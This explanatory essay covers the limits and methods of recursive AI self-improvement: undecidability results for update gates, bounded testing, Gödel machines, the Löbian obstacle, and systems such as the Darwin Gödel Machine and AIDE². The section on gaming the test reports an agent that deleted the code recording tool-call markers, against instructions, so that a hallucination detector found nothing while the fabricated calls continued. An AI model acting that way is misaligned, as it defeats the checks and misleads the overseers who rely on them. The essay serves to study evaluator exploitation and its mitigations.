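LaForge argues that even an AI that is an expert programmer can't predict whether its new code will work on every input or trap it in an endless loop, so it has to spend time testing and debugging the code. Because any change might cause an endless loop, at least two AIs would have to take turns improving each other and restoring each other from backup. LaForge also concludes that no single AI could become superhuman at every task. It would have to accept trade-offs that leave it stuck at a local maximum, a design that no small change improves even though better designs exist.

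Rice's theorem does imply one part of this, that no AI has a method that makes the prediction correctly for every possible piece of code. Greater intelligence wouldn't help, because an intelligent machine is still a physical device, as Fox (2024) points out in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. As far as physicists know, no physical device, not even a quantum computer, can compute anything that an ordinary computer couldn't with enough time and memory.

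Despite the theorem, an AI can sometimes predict what its own new code will do. For example, it can know without running a loop that counts down from 100 to zero that the loop will end. LaForge takes the theorem to mean that a programmer must examine a program's output because inspecting the code isn't enough. But the theorem rules out a general method based on examining output as well as one based on inspecting code. Tests cover a finite number of inputs, whereas reading the code can sometimes establish what will happen on every possible input.

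The theorem also doesn't cover how long testing takes. Testing can be slow even where the theorem doesn't apply. For example, checking a chip's design is a decidable problem because a chip is a finite circuit, but it is still slow and expensive.

A simple timer can shut down a new version that has stopped responding and restart a saved copy of the old one, so recovering from an endless loop doesn't require a second AI. A second AI also wouldn't get around the theorem, because one program can simulate two programs taking turns.

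The claim about a local maximum has the least support. Rice's theorem limits which programs an AI can recognise, but not which programs exist or which ones it can turn itself into. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) prove that no procedure can decide for every possible successor whether it is an improvement, but they also prove that a suitably designed program can rewrite itself into any other program. Such a program could therefore reach a much better design, though it might not recognise the design as better.

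Self-improvement loops built on language models tend to level off. In one method, Self-Refine, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, and the gains stop after a few rounds. Zhang and colleagues link such plateaus to models' unreliable judgement of their own work. They also describe how training on AI-generated text can make later models worse. Both problems are serious, but neither follows from Rice's theorem, and better feedback or data could reduce them.

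### No perfect update gate

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) make the objection more precise. They treat the current AI system as a program p and a proposed replacement as a program q. An update gate is an automatic check that accepts or rejects the replacement, such as a set of tests or another AI model that reviews the code. It must always reach a decision. The true score of p, written J(p), is how good p really is, whether or not anyone can measure it.

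A gate can have two desirable qualities:

- **Soundness:** it accepts q only if J(q) > J(p), so it never lets through a change that isn't an improvement.
- **Completeness:** it accepts q whenever J(q) > J(p), so it never blocks an improvement.

A gate that rejects everything is sound, and a gate that accepts everything is complete, but no gate can be both (Theorem 1 in the paper).

In the proof, a program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when its input is 0, and it scores 0 otherwise. Let p be a program that just outputs 0, so it scores 0. The candidate q first runs the gate on the proposal to replace p with q. It then outputs 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if the gate rejects.

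| Gate's decision | Output of q | True score of q | Gate's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 0, the same as p | It let through a change that was no improvement |
| Reject | 1 | 1, higher than p | It blocked an improvement |

The candidate, q, is good if the gate rejects it and bad if the gate accepts it, so the gate is wrong either way. q needs a copy of its own text to run the gate on that text. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a programmer can always write a program that has a copy of its own text.

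Moser and colleagues extend the result from this artificial score to any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, as long as at least one program scores higher than another. The score could be the success rate on a benchmark or the average reward in a simulated environment.

They acknowledge that Theorem 1 is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Their proof adds a recipe that takes the code of any gate and produces a candidate that defeats it. They see this as the formal counterpart of an AI learning to exploit its evaluator. The resemblance is loose, because an AI that cheats usually does what the tests reward instead of what its makers want, and it doesn't need to reverse the gate's decision to do so.

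### Searching, random choices and teams

An AI might not need to judge every proposal, because finding one good change in a long list would be enough. Theorem 2 rules out a general method for this too. Such a method would receive the current program p and the code of a generator that produces a list of proposals. It would have to return an improvement if the list contains one, and never return anything else.

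We can defeat a given searcher by building a generator whose list starts with a special candidate q and then repeats p forever. Candidate q runs the searcher on this same list and outputs 0 if the searcher picks q and 1 if it doesn't. If the searcher picks q, it has chosen a program no better than p. If it doesn't, it has missed the only improvement on the list.

Random choices don't help either. Suppose a gate flips coins and has at least a two-thirds chance of making the right decision about any proposal. Because the gate always finishes, a deterministic program could try every possible sequence of coin flips, calculate the probability that the gate accepts, and accept if that probability is at least a half. This program would be a sound and complete gate, which Theorem 1 rules out.

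Hiding the gate's code would make it harder for an AI to construct the candidate that defeats it, but that candidate would still exist, and the AI might learn to predict the gate's decisions from past ones or from reviewers' comments. A team of AI agents, even a million simulated researchers, can't have a general test of improvement either, because one program can simulate the whole team.

The theorems cover only fully automatic gates, so they don't apply to a gate that consults a person. But if Fox is right about physics, people can't compute anything that computers can't, so adding a person wouldn't let the gate judge every case correctly.

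Moser and colleagues write that their theorems "do not imply that self-improvement cannot occur". They have translated the theorems into Lean, so the mathematics isn't in doubt. But these are worst-case results, which show that every gate misjudges at least one proposal but not how often an AI would encounter such a proposal in practice.

The results do rule out one plan for self-improvement, which requires an AI to be able to certify every better successor before handing over to it. In related work, *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) defines general intelligence partly by performance on tasks the AI hasn't seen, and concludes that an agent with limited resources can't in general certify that it, or a modified successor, meets this definition. The agent may still get better at the tasks it can observe.

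### Judging some changes instead of all of them

A self-improving AI needs only a supply of changes that it can judge, not the ability to judge every possible program. It decides which changes to propose, so if it can't tell whether a clever piece of code will work, it can discard the code and write something simpler.

People who check software already work this way. Microsoft's T2 tool can prove that certain Windows driver routines always finish, although no tool could do this for every program. It helps that programmers write such routines for a purpose and usually have some reason to believe they will finish, whereas the program D in Turing's proof is designed only to make H wrong.

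An AI could make good progress even if its gate rejects most improvements, as long as the gate also keeps out harmful changes. If the AI's simulated researchers come up with 10,000 real improvements in a year and the gate lets through only 1% of them, the AI still gets 100.

The remaining part of the objection is that any sound gate blocks some real improvements, and in fact it blocks infinitely many. If it blocked only finitely many, a programmer could list them as exceptions and get a perfect gate, which Theorem 1 rules out.

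We can't tell from the theorem whether the blocked improvements are all useless contrivances like q or include important breakthroughs. A completely new kind of AI is probably harder to judge than a small change to an existing one, so a cautious gate could let through mostly small changes and block the larger gains. That would be a good reason to expect slower progress, but it depends on a guess about which ideas are hard to judge and doesn't follow from undecidability alone.

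### What finite memory and time limits change

Turing's proof assumes unlimited time and memory, which no real computer has. A computer with n bits of memory can be in at most 2ⁿ states. If it receives no new input and makes no random choices, each state determines the next, so it must either stop within 2ⁿ steps or return to an earlier state and repeat the same cycle forever. In principle, running it for 2ⁿ steps would show which, so the halting problem for such a machine is decidable.

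This doesn't help in practice, because even 1,000 bits of memory, enough for about 125 letters, allow roughly 10³⁰¹ states. The weights of Llama 3 405B alone take up about 6.5 trillion bits.

Turing's argument also has a version with a time limit. Suppose a predictor needs less than half a second to tell whether any program on the same computer will stop within one second. A programmer could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of what was predicted. The program waits for more than a second if the prediction is "yes" and stops at once if it is "no", so the predictor is wrong either way.

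For some programs, then, no method of prediction is both reliable and much faster than running them. This gives some support to LaForge's claim about speed, because an AI will sometimes have to run new code to learn what it does. But the argument applies to the hardest cases and doesn't show that they are common in AI research.

Endless loops are a minor problem for language models. Today's models usually do a limited amount of calculation for each token, and the operator can limit the number of tokens, so every answer ends whatever values the weights have. The surrounding code can get stuck, but a timer can stop it. It is much harder to tell whether new weights have made the answers better or worse.

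Fox uses time limits to question whether Rice's theorem applies to intelligence. Fox suggests that people would be less inclined to call ChatGPT intelligent if it gave the same answers but took a year over each one. If intelligence requires speed, two programs with identical outputs can differ in intelligence. Rice's theorem covers only properties that depend solely on what a program outputs for each input, so it would not apply to intelligence in that case.

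Fox rejects part of a 2021 argument by Alfonseca and colleagues on these grounds. LaForge mentions them in support of the claim that nobody can guarantee an AI's safety by examining its code. Alfonseca and colleagues used Rice's theorem to argue that no program can decide in general whether a machine is intelligent. Fox considers this unproven, and thinks that whether a machine is moral may also depend on its speed. For example, a self-driving bus that takes too long to choose the least harmful way out of an emergency may cause the worst outcome by doing nothing.

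This is less reassuring than it sounds because, as Fox accepts, a question can be undecidable even when Rice's theorem doesn't cover it. An example is whether a program answers every question of n letters within n seconds. For any program P, we can write a new program that responds to a question of n letters by running P for n steps. If P hasn't stopped by then, the new program answers at once; if P has stopped, it waits until the deadline has passed. The new program meets every deadline exactly when P never stops, so a general test for meeting deadlines would solve the halting problem.

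The difficulty comes from requiring the program to meet the deadline for infinitely many possible questions. A fixed list of questions with a time limit for each avoids this, but it leaves out every other question.

### What human researchers have already done

Human researchers have never had a general test of improvement, but they invented the transformer and made training far more efficient by trying ideas that looked promising and keeping those that worked. If improving AI required solving the halting problem, they would have failed.

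Simulated researchers could make progress in the same way if they can do the same work. In the thought experiment from *Intelligence explosion*, they also have an advantage because an AI can edit its weights and training algorithm, while people don't know how to edit their own neurons.

Programs have already found improvements to AI systems without solving the halting problem. Karpathy's agent sped up the training of a small chatbot, and AlphaEvolve did the same for Gemini. These examples refute the claim that undecidability makes self-improvement impossible. They also answer the possible objection that people recognise improvements by some kind of insight that no program can have. They are only weak evidence that self-improvement will accelerate, because the gains are small and people set up the work.

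The comparison with people is less reassuring for long chains of changes, because an AI that makes a bad change to itself may damage the judgement it needs to notice the mistake. A researcher who trains a bad model can still think clearly about what went wrong. The AI can reduce this risk by keeping the old version to check the new one, but the old version may miss the fault as well.

Even a very reliable gate could let some harmful changes through over a long run. Suppose each change it accepts has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing serious damage that nobody notices at the time. The chance that 1,000 changes cause no such damage is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 10,000 changes it is less than one in 20,000. Human researchers have often had months or years to discover faults in one system before building the next, but an AI that made thousands of changes in a few weeks would have much less time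 to find them.

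## How a program can be improved without a general test

An AI without a perfect test for whether a change to its program is an improvement can check something easier. It can measure whether the new version scores higher on a fixed set of tests within a fixed time, or it can look for a proof that the change helps. Testing always produces a result, but the scores are only a stand-in for what the AI's makers want. A proof can establish that a change is a real improvement if somebody has stated the goal in mathematical terms, but many real improvements have no proof.

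### Tests with a time limit

A bounded score is a measure of performance taken within a fixed time limit, so measuring it always finishes. With such a score and a finite list of candidates, Moser and colleagues prove that a simple search works (Theorem 3):

1. Run the current program for at most T steps and record its score.
2. Give the generator a fixed number of steps to produce a candidate. If it doesn't finish, skip that candidate.
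3. Run the candidate for at most T steps and record its score.
4. If the candidate scores higher than the current program, choose it and stop. Otherwise, return to step 2 for the next one.
5. If the list runs out, report that it contained no improvement.

This search picks only a candidate with a higher bounded score, and it finds any such candidate that the generator produces in time. It is also practical, since 100 candidates that each take ten minutes to write and an hour to test would take at most five days on one machine, or a little over an hour on 100 machines.

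The self-defeating candidate from the earlier proofs runs the searcher on its own list and then does the opposite of what the searcher decided. That trick fails here because the searcher may spend T steps on every candidate, so running it takes more than T steps. The candidate can't finish within its own limit, so it gets a bounded score of 0 and loses. Without the limit, it would eventually output 1, which makes it an improvement by the true score. The search is correct about the bounded score but misses a real improvement.

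### How the true score can fall while the test score rises

A program can do better on every test over several updates and still get worse. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which this happens, and with four tasks the chain has two updates. The true score counts the tasks a program eventually gets right, and the bounded score counts only those it gets right within the time limit.

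| Version | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Slow | Slow | Slow | Slow | 0 | 4 |
| After one update | Fast | Slow | Slow | Wrong | 1 | 3 |
| After two updates | Fast | Fast | Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 2 |

The original program solves every task but always exceeds the time limit. Each update makes the program solve one task quickly but stop solving another. The gate doesn't detect the loss because the slow answers never counted, so it accepts both updates. None of the programs refers to itself or is designed to fool the gate.

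The operator can correct this by running a longer test from time to time. If the slow answers take three times the usual limit, a test with four times the limit would give the versions scores of 4, 3 and 2, and the operator could restore the original. This works only if the operator has kept the old versions and the longer test allows enough time for the slow answers. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast the true score could fall if an AI adapted its proposals to the schedule of longer tests.

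The loss in this example matters only if slow answers are useful. A user who needs an answer within a minute loses nothing when the program gives up on tasks that would have taken an hour. The danger is greater for abilities that take weeks to show, such as keeping a research project on course, because checking them before each update would delay it by weeks.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Several groups have built systems that improve their own code by testing it. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues start with a simple coding agent, which consists of a language model and a Python program that gives the model instructions and tools. The model's weights never change, but the agent can rewrite the Python program. Each round has five steps:

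1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the records of the parent's tests and proposes a general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

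A parent's chance of selection is proportional to

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10 × (a − 0.5))) × 1 ÷ (1 + n),

where a is the share of tasks it solves and n the number of working agents it has already produced. An agent that solves 50% and has four such children gets a weight of 0.1. One that solves 20% and has none gets 0.047, so the system still tries it about half as often. This matters because the best agent's line of descent twice passed through a version that scored lower than its parent. A loop that keeps such versions can escape some of the local maxima that worry LaForge.

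Some of the proposals don't come from studying a particular failure. According to *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), the system first considers three standing goals, such as preventing empty answers, and has a 25% chance of pursuing each one that applies. When all three apply, they account for about 58% of the edits.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested the system on SWE-bench, a set of real problems reported in Python projects, and on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot set. The agents had learned to edit individual lines instead of overwriting whole files, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000.

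Simpler versions of the system show which parts of the design mattered. The Polyglot scores here come from a smaller set of 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row is the most relevant to recursive self-improvement. When the original agent did all the editing, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, so at most 11 points of the full system's 30-point gain came from improved agents being better editors. Even those 11 points are uncertain, because the full run cost more than twice as much and Zhang, Hu and colleagues report repeated runs only for Polyglot.

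Some of the gains also carried over to other models. The code evolved on SWE-bench raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on that benchmark from 19% to 59.5%. But the code evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini added only about one point when two Claude models used it, so some of the changes may suit only one model.

Luck can also make such a loop look better than it is. If 80 agents each had a 50% chance of solving any task, the best would typically score about 66% on a set of 60 tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine reduces this problem on SWE-bench by testing its top agents on 200 tasks.

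### Its successors

A coding test measures how well an agent solves problems, but a self-improving system would ideally choose agents for the quality of the successors they lead to. In *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, Wang (2018) simulated sets of up to about a million programs, each with its own probabilities of proposing others. Wang scored every program by the expected number of steps from it to the best one. When this score decided which proposed programs to accept, the number of steps grew only with the logarithm of the number of programs, so doubling the set added a roughly constant number of steps. But calculating the scores took longer than trying every program would have.

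The Huxley–Gödel Machine, from late 2025, estimates a score for each agent based partly on how well its descendants do. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a theorem that, under certain assumptions, a system with the exact score could do as well as one that proves its changes beneficial. The real system has only estimates from a limited number of tests.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead improves how an agent diagnoses its failures. A single failed task has many possible causes, which the agent can narrow down by comparing two of its own attempts, or its failure with another agent's success on the same task. Using a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the system raised its Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%. The same code with a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reached 96.9%, which leaves little room to measure further progress on Polyglot.

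*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that the Mendel system solved 78.3% of 60 SWE-bench tasks and the Huxley–Gödel Machine solved 56.7%. The two systems used different models, so the gap doesn't show how much the better diagnosis contributed.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that turns test results into proposed changes, and the agents can't change it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that procedure editable too. Its agents added a lasting memory and a record of what had worked. Agents that had developed such methods while reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots were then better at producing agents to grade Olympiad mathematics. This is evidence that a system can improve how it improves itself, but the researchers say they have not shown self-accelerating or unbounded improvement. In their main experiments, people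 still supplied the tests, the language model and the rule for choosing which agents to build on.

The system AIDE² applies the same idea to agents that do AI research. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, gave every candidate the same budget and graded its final answers on data it had never seen. In eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company Weco AI had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final version also matched or beat Weco's agent on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, which was not among the subjects used for selection. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

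But the company's own agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, did all the rewriting in the main run, while the agents it improved ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. When Srikanth and colleagues gave the rewriting job to one of the improved agents, it also found improvements, but the results were too noisy to tell whether it was any better at the job. AIDE² is therefore good evidence that an automatic loop can find better research agents, but weak evidence that those agents speed up the loop.

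### When an agent games the test

In a separate experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine clearly cheated. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes made up a tool call and its results instead of using the tool, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues asked the system to fix this. To detect the made-up calls, they put special markers in the record of every real tool call and checked whether the model copied them into its own text.

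One agent got a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the detector found nothing even though the invented tool calls continued. Another agent scored 1.67 honestly, partly by deleting claims about tools it hadn't used. A gate based on the score alone would have selected the agent that cheated.

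The detector's code was hidden from the agents, and cheating was more common when they could see it. AIDE² goes further by keeping the data used for final grades separate from the feedback that agents see. On programming tasks that weren't used for selection, the rate at which its agents improved their visible score without doing the job properly fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for the company's own agent. Nobody had selected directly for honesty, but a trick that works only on visible tests doesn't help an agent pass hidden ones.

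Some work, such as writing a paper, has no fixed test that could be hidden from the program. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system in which the evaluators evolve along with the agents. The evaluators change only between periods, so agents within a period compete under the same rules. Changing the evaluators makes tricks that worked on earlier ones less useful, but a rise in scores from one period to the next could then mean that the evaluators have become more lenient.

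*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that self-improvement is stronger when the check on it is more reliable. The most reliable checks are programs that verify formal proofs, and the least reliable is a model's unaided judgment of its own work.

### The Gödel machine

Even a fair test leaves some chance that a harmful change gets through, and over thousands of changes those chances add up. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) gives this as the reason for studying proof. If the axioms are true, a valid proof doesn't add a separate risk of failure with each change.

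The best-known design of this kind is older. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. It works as follows:

1. The program starts with an ordinary method for solving problems and a proof searcher. Its axioms describe the hardware, the program's own code, what is known about the environment, and a utility function that assigns a value to possible futures.
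2. The searcher tries out short programs that generate proofs. It works in phases, and in phase i it gives a program with prior probability P up to 2^i × P steps. In phase 10, for example, a program with a probability of 1/8 gets 128 steps.
3. Each of these programs can propose a rewrite and try to prove that making it now has higher expected utility than continuing to search.
4. If one succeeds, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher itself.

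The comparison in step 3 includes the value of any better rewrite the machine might find later, so a proof shows that waiting isn't worthwhile. Schmidhuber calls the change globally optimal in this sense. The claim depends on the axioms and the utility function being right.

Some proofs could be easy. If the machine finds a way to make part of its proof searcher twice as fast, it may be able to prove that the change would save more time over its lifetime than it takes to make, without calculating the exact utility of making the change or of not making it.

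The drawback is that the machine, like any other sound gate, misses infinitely many real improvements. Moser and colleagues show that this would be true even with unlimited time to search for proofs. Suppose the machine missed only finitely many, which we could list by hand. Under the score from Theorem 1, we could then determine whether a given program p ever outputs 1. We would run p while checking the list and searching for a proof that a program that simply outputs 1 is better. If p never outputs 1, that program is an improvement, so we would eventually find it on the list or among the proofs. We would therefore always get an answer, which would solve a form of the halting problem.

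Those missed improvements replace programs that never output 1, but nobody can prove that they never do. Such cases may be rare in AI research. A more common obstacle is that nobody can write the axioms. Zhang, Hu and colleagues give the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The tool may help or confuse the agent, depending on how the agent's language model was trained, and no known theory predicts which. The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore relies on tests instead of proofs, while keeping Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself.

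### Trusting a successor's proofs

A Gödel machine that replaces its proof searcher has to rely on proofs that the new searcher hasn't found yet. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff study a difficulty with this, which they call the Löbian obstacle after a theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

Consider a formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. We might expect it to prove, for any statement P, that if the system proves P, then P is true. Löb's theorem is that it can prove this only for statements that it can already prove outright. The argument has five steps:

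1. Suppose the system proves "if P is provable, then P is true".
2. Construct a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then P is true". Gödel showed how to build sentences that refer to themselves in this way.
3. If L is provable, the system can check the proof and so prove that L is provable. Combined with L itself, this gives a proof of P. The system can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if L is provable, then P is provable".
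4. Together with step 1, this gives "if L is provable, then P is true". But that is L, so the system has proved L.
5. The system can now prove that L is provable, and P follows.

A system that vouched for its own proofs of every statement would therefore prove every statement, including 1 = 2.

Suppose agent A takes an action only after proving it safe, and is designing a faster agent, B, that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. A can prove that B will do only what B has proved safe. To conclude that B's actions will be safe, A must also establish that whatever these axioms prove is true. By Löb's theorem, A can establish this only for actions it has already proved safe. But the purpose of building B is to find actions that A hasn't considered.

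One workaround is for A to give B a weaker set of axioms, which A can prove trustworthy from its own stronger ones. B must then give its own successor a weaker set still, so an agent that starts with ten levels of trust can hand over only ten times. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff show that technical constructions can avoid this limit, for example with an endless descending sequence of systems in which each can be used to prove the next trustworthy. These constructions work for agents that reason with certainty in an environment without chance events, even if the agents know only part of it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offer only a crude extension to probabilities and leave the general problem open.

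*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, made progress on probabilities by describing an algorithm that learns to trust its own future probability estimates. The algorithm needs far too much computing power to be practical.

An AI can also avoid the obstacle by restricting its changes. If it proves that new code will give the same outputs as the old code, only sooner, it doesn't need to trust a new way of reasoning. Or the old version can check each of the new version's proofs before the new version acts on it, but then the new version can act only as fast as the old one can check.

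Systems that rely on tests don't face the Löbian obstacle, because they never try to prove that a successor's reasoning is sound. The obstacle therefore doesn't prevent self-improvement, but it makes it harder to guarantee that a long chain of successors will keep the original goals.

### Proofs about real software

Proving ordinary software correct is practical but used to be very slow. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a proof that seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of C code, does what its specification requires. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took roughly 20 person-years.

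AI is greatly reducing the work this takes. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny automates much of the proof work, which helps explain the difference. On the easier task of proving existing Dafny programs correct, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

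Those figures date from September 2025, and models have since become much better at writing long proofs. Claude agents wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that is about 65 times as long as the whole seL4 proof, although mathematicians had already worked out the argument.

With software, somebody has to write the specification, and a careless one is as easy to game as a careless test. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

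A self-improving AI could already use proofs for some of its changes. It could prove that a faster version of a scheduling program gives the same results as the old one, or that a new tool never writes outside its own folder. Nobody has a specification for "better at AI research", so changes to a model's weights or instructions still depend on tests.

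## Whether a machine can build one more capable than itself

Tests and proofs can help an AI recognise a better successor, but only if it has one to examine. A stronger objection is that it will never have one, because a program can't give its successor any ability it lacks itself. If that were right, self-improvement would fail even with a perfect update gate. Whether the objection is right depends largely on what counts as an ability.

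### Ewert's halting detectors

A partial halting detector is a program that correctly determines whether some, but not all, programs will stop. Turing's proof allows such detectors. In *Programmer*, an excerpt from a 2023 book, Winston Ewert argues that an accurate detector can come only from a more powerful one. On this view, people who build an AI rely on their own ability to tell what programs will do, and they can give the AI only a weaker form of that ability.

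Ewert concludes that AI will never match people and that an AI can't build a slightly more intelligent AI, so there will be no singularity, the runaway process that would leave people far behind. Ewert also concludes that natural selection is too simple a process to have produced the human mind, and that the mind must come from a "non-computational form of intelligence".

A very simple program is a counterexample to the claim that no machine can build one more capable than itself. It runs any program it receives for up to T steps. It outputs "stops" if the program stops in that time and "don't know" otherwise, so it is never wrong. It can write a successor by copying its own code and replacing T with 2T. The successor settles every case the original does, as well as programs that stop after, say, 1.5T steps. After 30 rounds, the step limit is about a billion times the original.

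A person had to write the doubling rule, but they didn't need to know which programs stop between T and 2T steps. Ewert could reply that the new machine identifies these additional programs only by waiting longer.

Another kind of detector can build a successor that settles cases the original never could, however long it ran. Suppose the detector outputs "runs forever" when it finds a proof, from a set of axioms S, that a program never stops. One program it might examine searches for a contradiction in S and stops if it finds one. If S is consistent, that program runs forever, but the detector can't prove this, because Gödel showed that consistent axioms strong enough for arithmetic can't prove their own consistency. The detector can still write a successor with one extra axiom, that S is consistent, and the successor can settle the case easily. If the original axioms are true, so is the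 extra one. The detector can't prove from S that its successor is accurate, a limit related to the Löbian obstacle, but it doesn't need that proof to build the successor.

### How long a complete detector has to be

The core of Ewert's argument is sound. A detector that is right about every program up to a certain length must be about that long. Suppose a detector H is h bits long and decides whether each program of up to n bits halts, counting any input as part of the program.

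1. Write a program Q that contains H and the number n.
2. Q uses H to find every program of up to n bits that stops, runs them all and collects their outputs.
3. Q outputs the first string of bits that isn't in the collection, and stops.

No program of up to n bits outputs that string, so Q must be longer than n bits. Besides H, it contains only the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, and c bits of fixed instructions. Roughly, then,

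h > n − log₂ n − c.

If n is a million, log₂ n is only 20. About n bits would also be enough, because a detector could store how many programs of up to n bits stop, run them all side by side until that many had stopped, and classify the rest as never stopping. But no program can calculate how many stop for every n.

An AI that works entirely alone can't escape this limit by writing a longer program, because its own code is already a short description of whatever it will write. It therefore can't build a complete detector for programs much longer than its own code.

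Nobody is anywhere near this ceiling. The weights of Llama 3 405B take up trillions of bits. Yet people needed until 2024 to settle which Turing machines (a simple model of a computer) with five states and two symbols halt when started on a blank tape, and each of those machines can be described in about 44 bits. This also suggests that people's halting detectors are weaker than Ewert assumes.

### Could the original already do it?

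Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, sketches a similar argument as a proof by contradiction. Yampolskiy supposes that a program can't solve some problem, but rewrites itself and then solves it. The original program did the rewriting, so the rewriting was part of how it solved the problem. The original program could therefore solve the problem, which contradicts the assumption.

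This argument works only if "can solve" means "would solve eventually, with unlimited time and memory". Suppose a program would need 100 years for a calculation but can spend a month writing a new program that needs a day. The original could always have done the calculation, so nothing has improved in the unlimited sense, but its owner now gets the answer in about a month instead of a century. The online discussion *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* includes the same reply, that a machine can build only machines it could simulate, but the one it builds may run much faster than the simulation.

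Gains in speed can still run out. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that rewrites other programs to make them faster. If it rewrote its own code, it might speed itself up by 20% the first time, 3% the second and soon not at all. Each pass lets it find the same kinds of speedups more quickly, but doesn't enable it to find new kinds. A self-improving AI also has to get better at finding improvements.

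### Mahoney's bound

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop can print them. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. Yudkowsky's *Complexity and Intelligence* discusses a challenge to self-improving minds based on this idea.

Matt Mahoney (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, asked for a model in which agents have to work out for themselves how to improve, with no outside information and no outside test to select among random changes.

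Yampolskiy reports a model that Mahoney later developed. In it, a goal is a function that scores a program's output after t steps. A program has that goal if its score never falls and keeps rising. A second program improves on the first if, from some point on, its score is always higher. A recursively self-improving program writes a program that improves on it, which does the same, and so on forever.

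Some programs can write programs that score higher than they do, but these can be too trivial to count as an intelligence explosion. Suppose a program's score is the number it has output, and program k outputs k × t after t steps. Program 1 can write program 2, which can write program 3, and each scores higher than the one before after the same number of steps.

Mahoney proved that the complexity of the nth program, Pₙ, grows no faster than the logarithm of n. Anyone who has the first program and the number n can produce Pₙ by running the process for that many rounds. So, roughly,

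K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + log₂ n + c,

where K is Kolmogorov complexity and c is a constant. A million rounds add about 20 bits, and a billion add about 30. Yampolskiy takes this to mean that self-improving software could gain very little knowledge in practice.

### Whether bits measure capability

The bound is correct for a closed program, but complexity is a poor measure of capability. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and random moves, and became stronger than any human player by playing against itself. The finished network contains millions of numbers, but if the training run is exactly repeatable, rerunning the same short training program will recreate it. AlphaZero therefore became far more capable while gaining almost no complexity.

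Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure running time, so it excludes the computation that went into the network. A fast program can also be as short as a slow one. Conversely, adding a million random bits that a program never uses raises its complexity by about a million bits without making it better.

Real AI systems also get data from outside, which Mahoney's model excludes. An experiment with a yes-or-no result can add at most one bit of information, so 10,000 of them can add at most 10,000 bits. A gigabyte of laboratory measurements can add as many as eight billion bits. By Mahoney's bound, 10,000 rounds of revision without outside data can add only about 13 bits, plus the constant.

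The bound matters most for facts that an AI has no way to work out. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, gives the example of a person who privately chooses one of two goals. If everything the AI can observe is the same either way, no amount of thinking will reveal the choice. Lu also considers a learner that must identify one of 2^r possible rules by asking a teacher yes-or-no questions. The learner can waste fewer questions by improving how it asks, but in the worst case it still needs at least r answers, which is 20 for about a million rules.

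### Solving new kinds of problem

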